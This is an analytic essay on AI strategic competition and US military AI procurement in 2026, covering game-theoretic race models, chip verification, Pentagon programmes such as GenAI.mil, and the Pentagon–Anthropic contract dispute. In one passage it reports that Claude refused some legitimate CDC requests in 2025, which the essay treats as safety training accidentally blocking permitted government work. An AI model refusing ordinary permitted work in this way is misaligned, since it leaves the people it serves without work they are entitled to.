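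In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they develop. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack means to survive it and still be able to respond. The strategy is meant to ensure that the United States avoids disaster whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

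In a similar but more detailed proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", Mazarr suggests spreading out and hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, defending it, and keeping spares. An attacker who destroys three sites removes 60% of a country's computing power if it is split equally among five sites, but only 6% if it is split among 50, which is hardly worth the risk of war. Mazarr would also protect power, water and communications, train the public to cope with disruption, and have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

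Rivals could see this protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would invite panic. The comparison with nuclear weapons partly supports their warning. A missile hidden in a submarine does not grow more powerful, but a hidden AI project keeps improving, so a rival that expects to lose the ability to stop it may act before the protection is complete. Mazarr proposes combining protection with promises and with better intelligence about each other's projects. That would help, although hiding data centres makes intelligence harder to collect. Backup power and well-defended hospitals don't provoke rivals in this way, because they threaten nobody.

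Protection also takes money and engineers away from building better AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive one, because a country that recovers quickly from AI accidents can keep using the technology. This benefit depends on accidents being common and expensive. If they are rare, a country that spent less on protection could pull ahead.

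### Restraint that rivals can check

The United States could also try to convince its rivals that it would never use an AI advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine several ways of doing this and find most of them weak.

A leading country's promise not to attack proves little, because an aggressive government would make the same promise. Making a sacrifice in advance doesn't prove much either. An aggressive government would make it too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a war until it is strong enough to win. The penalty has to fall only on a government that breaks its word. Breaking a public promise damages a country's reputation, but a country that dominates the world may not care. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the country put valuable assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it attacked. The deposit must be worth at least as much to an aggressive government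 as domination would be. A sum that looks huge today might look trivial if AI made the country much richer. An election could also bring in a government with different aims.

Another approach is to make an attack technically impossible. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or engineers could build missiles that stop working in a rival's airspace. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove the refusals. The rival would also have to be sure that no secret models or missiles lacked these limits.

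Cold War missiles were easier to inspect than AI models are. Under a 1987 treaty the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but no comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do.

Checking the chips may be easier than checking the models. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a security processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had been used for. Two blocs that didn't trust each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would shut down if the processors disagreed. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000, the chance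 of catching at least one device from a compromised batch of n would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a single device. Sampling could help expose a large secret training project, but other checks would be needed to catch someone who used a single compromised chip to copy a finished model, because sampling would hardly ever find that chip.

Patell and Guest accept that no promise could fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, but they argue that real governments are unsure about both. If a rival would go to war once its fear passed 20%, as in the earlier example, measures that lowered that fear from 25% to 15% would be enough to prevent a war, and they would have to last only until the rival caught up. This makes restraint more practical than it first appears, though nobody can measure a foreign government's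 fear that precisely.

### RAND's game theory

Abraham and colleagues use game theory to study whether two countries would race to AGI. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for risks such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

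Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the increase is 12. The table shows the countries' expected rewards at different levels of risk. Its last column changes one of RAND's assumptions.

| Choices | c = 5 | c = 20 | c = 20, doubled if both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 70 each | 70 each | 70 each |
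| Only one accelerates | 77 for it, 53 for the other | 62 for it, 38 for the other | 62 for it, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each | 30 each |

When the risk lowers each country's payoff by 5, less than the 12 to be gained, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both end up with 65, although they could have had 70 if both had gone slowly. When the risk lowers payoffs by 20, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to, because it would then get 50 instead of 38. The two countries then need a way to assure each other that they are going slowly.

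That last result depends on assuming that a second racer adds no risk. If the risk doubles when both countries race, a country whose rival is racing gets a payoff of 38 by going slowly and 30 by racing too. Both then go slowly without any agreement. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption could change the game. They also assume that both countries have the same information and view of the risks, which is unlikely in practice.

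In a second version of the game, the countries choose again in each round until someone builds AGI. If each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, both can keep to the slow pace as long as AGI seems far off and both benefit more in the meantime from mutual caution than from a race. Cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats has less future benefit to lose. The threat also works only if each country can detect cheating, so inspections would be most useful if set up early.

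A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), adds sabotage as a choice. In its model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in the basic game each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a first strike makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes the accumulated risks of misuse and loss of control. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage to make actual sabotage rare.

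The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that if the winner takes everything, countries will race even at a high risk of extinction, because they see certain defeat as worse. In Abraham and colleagues' game, countries do this when each is sure that the other will race. The games show how such beliefs lead to a race, but not whether American and Chinese leaders hold them.

### What participants chose in RAND's exercises

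RAND has also run "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior American officials in a crisis and recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, which begins with intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for government support.

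Participants often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give companies access to classified data. They disagreed about China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. All of them had to judge technical claims they had no good way to check, and they wanted the government to be able to test such claims quickly.

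Abraham and colleagues' game would predict this split, since people who saw a large first-mover advantage chose to race and those who saw a large shared risk did not. The exercises are only modest evidence of what a president would do, because nobody in them faced real consequences. They also provide no evidence of how China's leaders would react to an American lead.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that participants in another scenario put most weight on preparations made before the crisis. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber threats, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan, much of which would also belong in a Rideout strategy.

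### Chinese reactions

China's government has objected for several years to the pursuit of military dominance through AI. In a position paper for a United Nations arms control conference in December 2021, it urged major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and warned of miscalculation and damage to the strategic balance. By Patell and Guest's standard this is not a credible signal, since the Chinese military was also looking to AI at the time for a chance to leap ahead. But it suggests that Beijing would see a declared American bid for dominance as a threat.

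Chinese scholars make a similar point about current American policy. In June 2026, the White House ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. In an analysis later published by Fudan University, the scholars predicted that other countries would feel pressure to catch up. They also warned that officers who trusted AI too much in a crisis could mistake a local clash for a deliberate signal. This is the security dilemma from a rival's perspective, and it gives rivals a reason to compete harder rather than to attack.

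Mazarr reports that, by most accounts of official thinking in China, experts there see a gradual contest in which using AI widely is as important as having the best model, and they don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. If so, the main condition for a preventive war, the expectation of such a defeat, is missing for now. This evidence is second-hand, and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that there has been comparatively little rigorous study of how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China.

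A breakthrough at a private company might also alarm Beijing before anyone in Washington had decided how to use it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

The two governments have few ways to calm such fears quickly. Fudan University points out that, unlike nuclear arms control, military AI has no established channels for reporting accidents or explaining unexpected behaviour. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement didn't provide for inspections or cover conventional weapons or cyberattacks.

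## How governments organise and buy military AI

A military normally buys a weapon in a fixed order. Officers set the requirements, the government budgets for the weapon, a contractor develops it, testers check it against the requirements, and a factory produces it for years. In Western countries, this typically takes five to ten years from concept to deployment, according to Ruzic. The method works tolerably for an aircraft carrier because the navy's needs change little while the ship is being built.

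Buying to a fixed specification over several years suits AI badly. American companies release new models every four to six months, by Elbaum's count, so a five-year programme would span 10 to 15 generations of models. Officers can't specify abilities that no model has yet, and a contractor who builds exactly what they asked for will deliver something obsolete. A contract for a tank also describes a finished product, whereas AI companies keep changing theirs. A military that buys one version will soon fall behind, but if it buys whatever is newest, it gets something nobody has tested for the job.

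Approvals add further delay. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to sign an *authorisation to operate*, which accepts the security risk of running it there. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer in the US Army, Navy and Air Force. The Army also needs a separate approval to move the same software from an office network to equipment in the field. The Department of Defense (2024) acknowledged in a task force report that the security concerns around generative AI, which produces text, images or code, were changing faster than its approval process could.

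If a company releases a model every T months and approval takes A months, military users have the newest model for a fraction 1 − A/T of the time. With a release every five months, they have it 80% of the time if approval takes one month, 40% if it takes three months, and never if it takes six.

### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, tried to speed this up with an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He set up seven "pace-setting projects" and made new rules about models, waivers, data and system design.

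| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Have elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Build AI agents that help commanders plan campaigns and carry out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations of war against opponents that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence about enemy equipment into new weapons "in hours not years" |
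| Project Grant | Replace fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Give frontier models to all three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to use AI agents in office work |

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using other software as it goes.

The projects address a weakness of large programmes, which can run for years before anyone has to admit failure. Each project got a single leader, who had to report progress every month and show the project working with real users within six months, by July 9. Every service, combat command and agency also had to name at least three projects to follow these.

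Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. Some of the work may have gone well in secret. But the demonstrations were supposed to show that the strategy had produced something useful, and without them outsiders can't tell whether the projects are late or have failed. Project Grant would be hard to judge even with a demonstration, because Hegseth described its purpose vaguely.

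A few details about Swarm Forge are public. In January, troops in Florida launched four small drones, some carrying explosives, in what officials called the first drone swarm attack on American soil, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defence contractors. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon then acknowledged shortfalls in its existing swarms, asked companies for better ones, and planned a demonstration called Crucible for June.

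#### GenAI.mil

There are much better public figures for GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial chatbots on sensitive but unclassified material. It opened in December 2025, a month before the strategy. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, Harper (2026) quoted a senior official who said that 1.7 million people had used the site by September, and that about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. About 80,000 people in the department used such tools at the start of Trump's second term. A day after Harper's report, Graham (2026) gave a higher number in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The number of users in one week can't exceed the total to date, so the officials must have used different dates or definitions.

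Gaining so many users in nine months is impressive for an organisation that often needs years to adopt software, but it is weaker evidence of military benefit. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that they did not want to use the site's models for combat. Users typically draft transport requirements and reconcile supply reports with them.

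Some of the use is also compulsory. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff could not bring in any work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to an inbox or build agents. But a senior official had said months earlier that staff had built 100,000 agents on the site, so access probably varies. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, reported in November that early results in the armed services had sometimes fallen short of the hype.

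Hegseth wanted future funding to depend mainly on measures of how much people used each system and how it affected their missions. Usage is easy to count but also easy to inflate. A chatbot that a million clerks open once a day will score far higher on usage than a program that a dozen submarine officers need once a year. Measures of mission effect could correct for this, but they are much harder to produce.

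### New models within 30 days

Hegseth also wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. If approval now takes three to six months, meeting the target would cut two to five months from the American fielding time and lengthen the usable window by the same amount. That is a large gain when the lead is six to nine months, but only for uses in which approval causes most of the delay, and not for those held up by other work, such as connecting a model to an old radar.

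The Pentagon was slow to give staff access to new suppliers' models. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February that it was adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil and had added Grok just before Christmas. But *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff could not use either until August 31. That day the site offered GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI's latest model was GPT-5.6 Terra. A person familiar with the company's work told DefenseScoop that the newer model would follow soon. A company's first approval probably takes much longer than its later updates, because officials have to examine its whole service rather than just a new model. So the launch shows that adding a supplier can take more than six months, but it is weaker evidence of whether the Pentagon can meet the 30-day target afterwards.

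Deploying AI on secret networks is harder still, and the models most useful in combat have to run there. On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised to supply AI for its most classified networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every five months, officials would have about 19 models a year to approve, or one every 19 days. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon has not enlarged its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

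Chips are another constraint. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wants it to choose models sized for each job, because it lacks the computing capacity to put AI into everything. This is sensible, but a purchasing rule that favours the newest model works against it, since a smaller, older model may summarise supply reports just as well for much less money.

### Waivers, data and replaceable parts

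Many of the obstacles to fielding AI are the Pentagon's own rules. Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that isn't in a law passed by Congress, including rules on testing, contracts and hiring. Kane and Chaudhry think clearing away such rules was long overdue. But the board meets only once a month, so a team that hits an obstacle the day after a meeting could use up its 30 days waiting for the next one, unless somebody settles the matter sooner.

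Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time. If it waives a rule for a Navy project, an Air Force project with the same problem still needs its own waiver. He would rather each service accepted the others' approvals by default. Hegseth called for officials to recognise each other's network approvals quickly. That would help more than a long series of waivers, because most of the delay comes from repeating the same checks.

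The data rules are meant to stop offices from treating the information they collect as their own property. Hegseth gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data to the Pentagon's central AI office, which can order them to release data to any cleared user with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses must explain why within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can overrule the refusal or take it to the deputy secretary. This shifts the burden of proof to the person refusing from the person asking, who usually has to explain why they need the data.

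Data also has to be usable once it is found. If the Army wants to retrain a Navy model on Army recordings, but the two services label objects differently or store files in different formats, engineers have to convert everything first. Courtney thinks common standards for describing datasets and models would help more than anything else in this area. Little is public about how well the services have complied with the order.

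Hegseth's last design rule requires AI systems to have parts that other companies can replace without the main contractor's help. Otherwise, a contractor that controls the connections between parts can charge what it likes for changes or refuse to make them, and the military has to keep using the model that came with the system.

The Pentagon soon had to try this out when it fell out with Anthropic over contract terms in early 2026 and began removing Claude from its classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90% of the work had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because any company can fall behind. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude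 and found Grok much faster than both, though these claims deserve some caution because he was defending his own decision.

The switch is still the best evidence that the military can replace a frontier model in a working system within months. It doesn't show that the January rule made this possible, since Palantir had designed Maven long before. Replacing a model is also harder than swapping a standard part, because instructions that worked well with Claude may work badly with Grok, and users have to relearn which answers to distrust.

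Hegseth also preferred competition to central planning, and the Pentagon's drone purchases follow the same approach. Companies bring their drones to trials called Gauntlets, and the winners get orders. This favours working products over promising proposals. The department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). That number is modest, since Ukraine makes as many in less than six days at the rate of four million a year that Scharre gives.

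### The president's memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump extended much of this approach to the intelligence agencies through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, revoked some of its restrictions.

In a memorandum, Trump told agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff "without delay". The 30-day deadline for new models comes from Hegseth's strategy, not the memorandum's published text, although Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to Trump. Agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI to their needs, but they may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and they should share what they build. The preference for existing AI makes sense for general models, which companies can improve much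 faster than any agency could. The exception leaves room for the specialised systems that Horowitz thinks rivals would find hardest to copy.

Several orders came with deadlines:

- By September 3, White House officials were to draw up a plan for secure computing centres and a range for testing AI.
- By October 3, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly take on the best models from several suppliers. The aim was to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use.
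- By the same date, they were to start exchanging data and models for common tasks, create a training course, and begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts to call on.

Trump wanted to close the same gap that the official with Claude at home complained about. But several of the orders depend on money that Congress has yet to provide, and the memorandum provides none.

The memorandum also makes supplying the government riskier. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. Trump wants the government to have several suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. But only a few companies build frontier models, so each termination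 leaves the government more dependent on the rest. The threat of termination could also make a company more accommodating or persuade it to avoid government work.

### What Congress requires

Neither Hegseth's board nor the president can waive an act of Congress. Trump had signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025, three weeks before Hegseth issued the strategy. Courtney describes its main AI provisions:

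| Section | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1512 | A policy within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, on the security and governance of AI |
| 1513 | Security standards for AI technologies, based on the risk they pose |
| 1515 | Training on AI as part of the compulsory cybersecurity course |
| 1533 | A team from several departments, by June 2026, to set common standards for assessing models |
| 1534 | "Sandboxes", which are isolated computing environments for trying out AI |
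| 1535 | A steering committee on the future of AI |

The act and the strategy have different priorities, but they don't conflict entirely. A shared sandbox would let a small company try its software on realistic military systems before it had full approval, and common standards could save one service from repeating another's checks. If the team set up under section 1533 did its job well, the 30-day target would be easier to meet. Courtney complains that neither Congress nor Hegseth told the people who write the contracts how to satisfy both the act and the strategy.

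### Budgets

The Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Of this, $1.15 trillion was to come through the ordinary budget and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by a simple majority. Important members of Congress have wavered over the reconciliation bill. The Air Force was counting on that bill for $16 billion, including money for F-35 fighters and missiles, and the Space Force for $12 billion. If it fails, the Pentagon may have to choose between expensive conventional weapons and cheap autonomous ones.

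These totals don't show how much the United States spends on military AI. Much of that spending is hidden inside larger programmes, as when the Army buys a targeting aid as part of a combat vehicle.

The Pentagon usually plans a budget about two years before it can spend the money, a period that spans four to six generations of AI models. Hegseth got around this delay in 2026 by using funds from the large 2025 tax and spending law and a reserve held back from other programmes. One-off money can start a project quickly, but it is a poor way to pay for computing, because a service with two million users costs about as much to run next year as this year.

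### One central body or separate services

The American armed services buy most of their own equipment, and each has developed its own way of buying AI. Courtney thinks the Navy is probably the furthest ahead. Its Task Force 59 tested commercial uncrewed boats in the Middle East, deliberately bypassing the usual purchasing process, and used AI to detect unusual activity at sea. The Air Force has the best written guidance, which it produced with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but program offices are free to ignore it. The Army buys AI through the separate offices that manage its vehicles, aircraft and soldiers' equipment, so two offices may buy incompatible versions of the same thing.

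A central buyer could avoid such duplication, share data and bargain harder with suppliers. But the people closest to a job usually understand it best. Software for tracking submarines has to suit sonar operators, and officials in Washington may not know what the operators need.

The Pentagon's central AI body, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after Trump told agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI. Only the name changed, and existing programmes and contracts continued, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The office runs Maven and GenAI.mil, and under the January strategy it can order the release of data and rank other offices' projects by speed and effect. The services still run their own programmes, so its influence depends heavily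 on support from Hegseth and his deputies. Central bodies also need staff, and the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

The Space Force is one example of a service that buys quickly for itself. It gave new "portfolio acquisition executives" more freedom to invest in whatever their part of the force most needs. The Space Force announced that between May and July 2026 it awarded or planned 13 agreements worth more than $500 million, under looser rules than those for ordinary contracts. This is good evidence that it can sign agreements quickly, but it doesn't yet show whether the products work.

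A newsletter from the Naval Postgraduate School (2026) explains how buying systems quickly can cause problems later. A system may do well in a small demonstration but be hard to maintain once thousands of people use it. The leaders who bought it get credit for delivering it early, but their successors have to pay for repairs. AI software avoids part of this problem when a supplier can replace the model, but drones, radios and computers still need spare parts.

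#### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth has centralised drones more than any other part of military AI. At the start of July 2026 he put uncrewed systems, and defences against them, under one manager (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. He said that war was changing too fast for the purchasing system to keep up (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

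In the US military, the services recruit, train and equip forces, and combat commands such as CENTCOM use them. The new command would have "service-like authorities", so it could also do some of the services' work. Special Operations Command, created in 1987, already combines both roles and has its own budget for equipment that only its forces need.

The organisers of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command set out a timetable on November 30, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They planned to consult Congress about the command's purchasing powers by the end of December, send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command operating by October 1, 2027. A new command of this kind needs a law, but the organisers wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers to it if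 Congress did not act. The next secretary could take those powers back, so companies might hesitate to build factories that depend on them.

A separate command would give drones a powerful advocate. Officers who had made their careers in it would have little reason to object to projects like the X-47B, a carrier drone that Horowitz thinks was dropped because of bureaucratic resistance. The command could also buy one design in large numbers instead of letting each service order a few of its own.

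Britain's decision to put its air force in charge of naval aviation is a warning against giving a single command too much control over drones. Drones have even more varied uses than naval aircraft did. An infantry company needs them as ordinary equipment, and a command built around drones might neglect how they work with tanks, ships and artillery. The usual remedy is for the central command to buy common parts and set standards while the services decide how to use drones in combat. Whether Hegseth's command will work this way depends on its powers, which Congress has not yet settled.

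Setting up the command will also take a year from announcement to first operations, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI. To organise it, Owen West took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with commercial technology companies, so the reorganisation has already taken a leader away from other work to speed up buying. The year's delay matters less if the main problem is a shortage of drones, because factories will take years to catch up anyway.

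### Russia and Ukraine

Countries at war buy weapons differently. Ruzic describes how Russia improved its Lancet drone through direct contact between the manufacturer and the soldiers using it. When soldiers complained about range, explosive power or vulnerable radio links, engineers responded within weeks, without formal certification. Each Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, and trackers using public sources had recorded roughly 2,800 strikes by mid-2024. Russia claimed that 77.7% hit their targets, so each hit would cost about $45,000. Even at half that rate, a hit would cost about $90,000, and the targets are often worth millions.

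Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by the cost of each useful effect, as well as by accuracy and reliability. This is a good idea for expendable weapons, but it works less well for a system that warns of nuclear attack, where the harm from one failure could outweigh any saving. Russia's method also has serious drawbacks. The Lancet depends on smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia processors, and Ruzic says there is minimal oversight of how it chooses targets.

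The comparison with Western programmes of five to ten years is somewhat unfair, because it compares modifying an existing drone with creating a new system. Western companies also move quickly when they can learn from soldiers. German manufacturers, for example, send Ukrainian units software updates directly, based on what happened in combat.

Ukraine has gone furthest in bringing civilian technology into the war. The government's Brave1 programme gets drones, image-recognition software and jamming equipment into combat within weeks. Donors to funds such as United24 and Come Back Alive can pay for a unit's specific needs within days. Programmers work near the front to fix faults as they appear. Since July 2025 Ukraine has also invited foreign companies to test their products in the war. This gives them evidence that no American test range can provide, because Russian forces are trying to defeat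 the equipment.

Ruzic argues that other countries can copy some of these methods but not the whole system, because people accept the risks only when their country's survival is at stake. A peacetime army could send engineers to live with its units, or tie contracts to performance in realistic trials, but it would struggle to persuade soldiers to rely on equipment that fails often. Decentralised buying on this scale probably also leaves Ukraine with many kinds of drones that need different parts and training, which is the problem Hegseth's new command is meant to solve.

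### Britain

Britain, whose purchasing traditions are similar to America's, wants to match some of this speed. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible for defence readiness, has called Ukraine "a laboratory for war" and wants to cut procurement times from six years to two. Two years would be fast for a vehicle or a radar, but it is long enough for four to six generations of AI models, so a two-year AI procurement would work only if the contract let the military change the model during that time.

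By Pollard's account, Britain's deliveries of drones to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. The increase shows that production and contracting can speed up, but it is weak evidence that British forces can take in new equipment as quickly. Buying for Ukraine is easier in some ways, because Ukrainian soldiers say what they need and use it at once, and Britain doesn't have to train its own forces or maintain the drones for decades.

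### China

China's government tries to benefit from commercial technology without waiting for a war. Under its policy of *military-civil fusion*, it encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share research, people and equipment, so that civilian advances can reach the military through established channels. Ruzic adds that the state can set technical standards for civilian and military AI directly, whereas Western countries negotiate them with companies, and that it supports the industry continuously, even when no war is near.

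This ought to help most with the problems that slow the American services. If one authority could decide how everyone labels data, nobody would have to convert it. Yet the researchers in RAND's review of Chinese military journals still called for standard measurements and more usable data, which suggests that people don't necessarily follow a standard just because someone has the authority to set it. Ruzic acknowledges that the Chinese system is opaque and that his account relies on what outsiders can observe, such as exercises and official papers. Nobody has published a Chinese fielding time to compare with the three to six months that American network approvals take.

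Some Chinese writers see slow Western procedures as a weakness to exploit. In two articles in the PLA's newspaper, in 2023 and 2025, Wang Ronghui described "dissipative warfare", which aims to disrupt an enemy's military, political and economic systems faster than the enemy can restore order. Ruzic interprets this as a plan to act while Western forces are still waiting for human review and certification. Two articles by one writer don't establish what the PLA will do, but the delay they point to is real. It affects purchasing as well as combat, because a military that needs three months to approve a countermeasure will stay behind an opponent who changes a jammer every month.

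## Who controls AI that the military rents from companies

Private companies own the frontier models behind the present lead. They sell these models to customers around the world, release new versions every few months and can set conditions on their use. By contrast, in 1945 the American government owned the world's only nuclear weapons, and no company could withdraw them or change how they worked.

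A company that supplies an AI model to a military can write limits on its use into the contract or train the model to refuse certain requests. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can also change the model or cut off access without asking the military. Wherever the model runs, the company can decline to sell the next version. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how much control a company should have over the military's use of its model.

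### Anthropic's limits

The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

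Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. Once it had delivered a model, it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It could make changes only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving.

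Anthropic still influenced how a model behaved after delivery, because it had trained the model. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected bad intent. But the episode shows that a developer's safety training can accidentally block legitimate government work.

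### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

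Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Emil Michael of the Pentagon negotiated by email. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also objected to mass surveillance, arguing that legislators had written the existing laws without AI in mind and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

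Michael later told the court that at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. He took this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Michael still had a practical point, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

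A real operation added to the distrust. The press reported in February that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Lin's order doesn't name the operation, but it was probably this raid. It is unclear whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or objected to the mission. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

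Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without Anthropic's limits. The first threat implied that Claude endangered the military, and the second that the military couldn't do without it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

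### The ban

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could also do business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The next day the United States began its campaign against Iran, in which planners used Claude.

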